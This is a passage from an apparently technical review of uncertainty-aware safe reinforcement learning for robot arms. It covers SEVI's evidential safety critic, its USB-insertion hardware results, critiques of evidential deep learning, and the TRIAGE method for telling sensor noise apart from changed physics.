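SEVI's safety critic uses this method to predict the chance that an action leads to a safety violation, with later violations discounted. The target is 1 if the violation happens immediately and otherwise the discounted prediction for the next state. The critic works with the logarithm of the odds, so m can take any value, and then converts m back into a probability. Its loss has two parts:

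loss = −log(likelihood of the target) + λ |target − m| (2ν + a)

The second part penalises the network for claiming strong evidence where its estimate is wrong.

Working in log odds can understate random dangers. Suppose an action causes a violation 10% of the time, and the training targets are clipped to 99% for a violation and 1% otherwise. The log odds are +4.6 or −4.6, and their mean is −3.7, which corresponds to a probability of 2.5%. Shithil and Liu set the critic's limits using recorded runs, which can partly compensate for this bias.

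### When SEVI hands over control

Before each action, SEVI compares the critic's outputs with two limits. The recovery policy takes over if

predicted risk ≥ risk limit, or epistemic variance ≥ uncertainty limit

It moves the arm towards a safer position, and the task policy resumes once its proposed action passes both checks. For the USB task, the limits are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Changing both by 20% altered the success rate by less than 5%. SEVI has two critics and uses the higher of their risk values and the higher of their uncertainty values. The critics form a minimal ensemble, but SEVI does not measure their disagreement.

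The recovery policy learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm out of near-failures. Training used the offline method TD3+BC and rewarded lower predicted risk. SEVI does not check the recovery policy's actions, so in a situation unlike any of the recordings, it may replace one unfamiliar action with another.

The uncertainty check also does not depend on how close the arm is to danger. A variance of 0.45 is a standard deviation of 0.67 in log odds. One standard deviation either side of the predicted risk gives a range of about 34% to 66% when that risk is 50%, and 0.9% to 3.5% when it is 1.8%. SEVI intervenes in both cases. RAZER would allow an equally uncertain plan if it left a large enough safety margin.

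### More data, less uncertainty

Shithil and Liu tested whether the epistemic estimate responds to missing data. They collected 200 trajectories from one region where USB insertions tend to fail, trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of them, and evaluated each version on the same 50 held-out trajectories. Average uncertainty fell with each increase in training data, over three training runs.

The decline is in the right direction, and few of the methods described here have been tested so directly on data from a physical robot. But the test varied only the amount of data. More data also makes predictions more accurate, and the second part of the loss lets ν grow where errors are small, so the decline may partly reflect a better fit. A stricter test would also vary the noise alone, as de Jong and colleagues did by shuffling labels.

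### Inserting a USB connector

In the main hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard without pressing too hard or touching protected areas. Shithil and Liu trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and tested each final policy 50 times. The table shows average success after training and unsafe events per session, with standard deviations for the events. SERL is a standard pipeline for learning on real robots. SQRL is an earlier kind of safety critic that predicts risk without estimating uncertainty, and in this test it uses the same recovery policy as SEVI.

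| Method | Success | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
| SERL | 71% | 56 ± 7 |
| SAC | 61% | 49 ± 4 |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 70% | 37 ± 6 |
| SQRL with recovery | 68% | 35 ± 3 |
| SEVI, triggered by risk only | 66% | 32 ± 5 |
| SEVI, triggered by risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 ± 4 |

With the risk trigger alone, SEVI performed about the same as SQRL. Adding the uncertainty trigger cut unsafe events by 53% and raised the success rate by 17 percentage points. Only the rule for intervening changed, and the difference is several times its standard error even with only three sessions. This result is stronger evidence than RACER's trial provides that an epistemic estimate can prevent accidents on a physical robot. The benefit was smaller in simulation, where the uncertainty trigger cut unsafe events by 34% on a task with stacked blocks and 14% on one with a nut and peg.

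Uncertainty is a poor trigger on its own, because a critic can be certain that an action is dangerous. For uncertainty alone, Shithil and Liu give a numerical comparison only for the three tasks together. Using both triggers led to 31% fewer unsafe events than uncertainty alone and 24% fewer than risk alone. These percentages imply totals of about 695 events for uncertainty alone, 626 for risk alone and 479 for both, nearly all in simulation. A plot of the USB results also shows the combination doing best.

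The USB comparison was repeated for two situations to check that the result did not depend on one way of recovering. The second trigger reduced unsafe events from 32 to 16 when the arm had hit something, and from 33 to 15 when it had become stuck.

The case for replacing an ensemble with SEVI is weaker. In tests of prediction alone, with distracting objects and rearranged cables, SEVI had a balanced accuracy of 74% and an ensemble had 64%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe trajectories detected and the share of safe ones classified as safe. SEVI detected only 57% of the unsafe trajectories under these conditions. Shithil and Liu did not let an ensemble trigger recovery on the robot, so it is unclear which method would prevent more accidents. SEVI's critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and the ensemble took 8.2. Both are fast enough for this task, because the arm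 chooses an action every 100 milliseconds.

The event counts also leave out failures before the sessions began. Setting SEVI's limits took 50 failed runs, which is more than the difference of 41 unsafe events between SEVI and SERL in one session. An engineer can reuse the data from those runs only if the critic remains accurate. The tests used one arm, one connector and one motherboard, so they do not show how often a new task would require new failures.

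### Objections to evidential estimates

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found a basic flaw in the loss that SEVI uses. The data determine how widely the predictions should spread in total, but not how much of the spread is epistemic. With a = 2, for example, the following three settings make exactly the same prediction and fit any dataset equally well:

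| ν | b | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |

The penalty on evidence does not resolve this, because it favours small values of ν however much data there is. Meinert and colleagues found that the method still works to some extent because training stops before ν reaches that extreme. Large errors push ν down quickly, so its final value reflects how slowly the network learned each part of the data. They conclude that only relative differences in the epistemic estimate are meaningful. In their test, the aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7 for data with a constant noise level of 3.

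Noise also causes large errors, so it lowers ν and is mistaken for missing data. Meinert and colleagues suggest dividing the error by the predicted spread before applying the penalty, and using 1/√ν as the epistemic measure. Like the ratios in the discussion of RE-SAC, this removes the noise level from the formula. SEVI uses the original loss and formula, so some of its interventions may respond to unpredictable contact instead of unfamiliar situations. Those interventions could still prevent accidents, particularly if the risk estimate understates random dangers.

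Other studies reach similar conclusions. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh datasets and used the spread of its predictions as the standard. The evidential networks' estimates did not match that spread, and their width depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that many evidential classifiers are trained toward a fixed amount of evidence, equal to 1/λ. A classifier with λ = 0.01 ends up as confident as if it had been trained on about 100 observations, even if the real number is a thousand or a million. In their experiments, the estimated epistemic uncertainty hardly changed as the dataset grew.

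SEVI's coverage test found the opposite, but this does not contradict Shen and colleagues' proof. The proof concerns a different family of losses, mainly for classification, and describes fully trained networks with unlimited data, whereas SEVI's critic learned from at most 200 trajectories. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a further problem during training. A model's gradients vanish where it has no evidence, so it cannot learn from the samples that would help it most.

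Defenders of evidential learning accept much of this criticism. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of ranked items from users' clicks, treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It adds a reward for spreading belief over several explanations and stops training early, so that the estimate does not collapse to a single point. Jürgens and colleagues note that many uses only require ranking inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. SEVI's fixed limit needs calibration, like the limits on ensemble disagreement that Young discusses. Shithil and Liu calibrated SEVI's limit on recorded runs.

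Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on different subsets of the data, then teaching one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This takes more computation in training but still needs only one pass at run time, and it detected unfamiliar images better than the standard evidential methods. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, from 2026, applies the original evidential approach to a learned model of the environment and penalises plans for both predicted violations and uncertainty.

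### TRIAGE: a different response to each cause

SEVI responds to high risk and high uncertainty in the same way. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) argue that the response should depend on the cause. If a sensor is noisy, the robot needs a better reading, and weakening its movements will not help. If an object is heavier than expected, the readings are fine, but the robot needs to change its movements.

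TRIAGE adds two checks to a trained policy. Its aleatoric score is the distance between the current observation and those from normal operation, adjusted for how much each measurement usually varies. A high score triggers a cleaner reading. Its epistemic score is the error of five networks that jointly predict the next observation. These networks train on noisy inputs with clean targets, which makes them less sensitive to sensor noise. When the error is high, TRIAGE scales down each action by 30%.

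TRIAGE uses these labels to separate faulty sensors from changed physics, which is not their usual meaning. It labels observations unlike any from normal operation as aleatoric, whereas most systems described here would treat them as a sign of missing data. Its epistemic score measures prediction error after an action, not disagreement beforehand, so it cannot prevent the first bad action.

Kumar and colleagues tested it on a simulated Franka arm that lifts a cube. The table shows success rates over 1,000 episodes with added sensor noise, a cube with double the normal mass, or both.

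| Controller | Normal | Sensor noise | Heavy cube | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always clean the reading | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Always reduce the action | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Both responses if either score is high | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| TRIAGE | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

With the heavy cube, applying both responses did slightly worse than leaving the policy alone. With sensor noise, reducing every action also hurt performance. The same uncertainty signals thus helped or hurt depending on the response, which supports matching the response to the cause. The scores usually distinguished the two disturbances, with sensor noise triggering the epistemic response on only 1.8% of steps. The paper's near-zero correlation between the scores, 0.048, comes from a separate experiment on tracking pedestrians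 in video, not from the arm.

Setting the epistemic limit required a trial run of the whole system. A limit based on recorded transitions was exceeded on more than 98% of steps in normal operation, because errors were five to ten times larger once the policy was running. After a 300-step calibration run, false alarms fell below 1%. On a physical robot, limits chosen from recorded data could fail in the same way.

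The cleaner readings are the least realistic part of the test. The simulator produced them by adding fresh noise to the true state five times and averaging the results. A physical arm would have to estimate its true state from imperfect readings, for instance with a Kalman filter. The results with sensor noise therefore probably overstate what TRIAGE would achieve on hardware. The result with the heavy cube depends much less on the cleaner readings, but it has not been tested on a real arm either.
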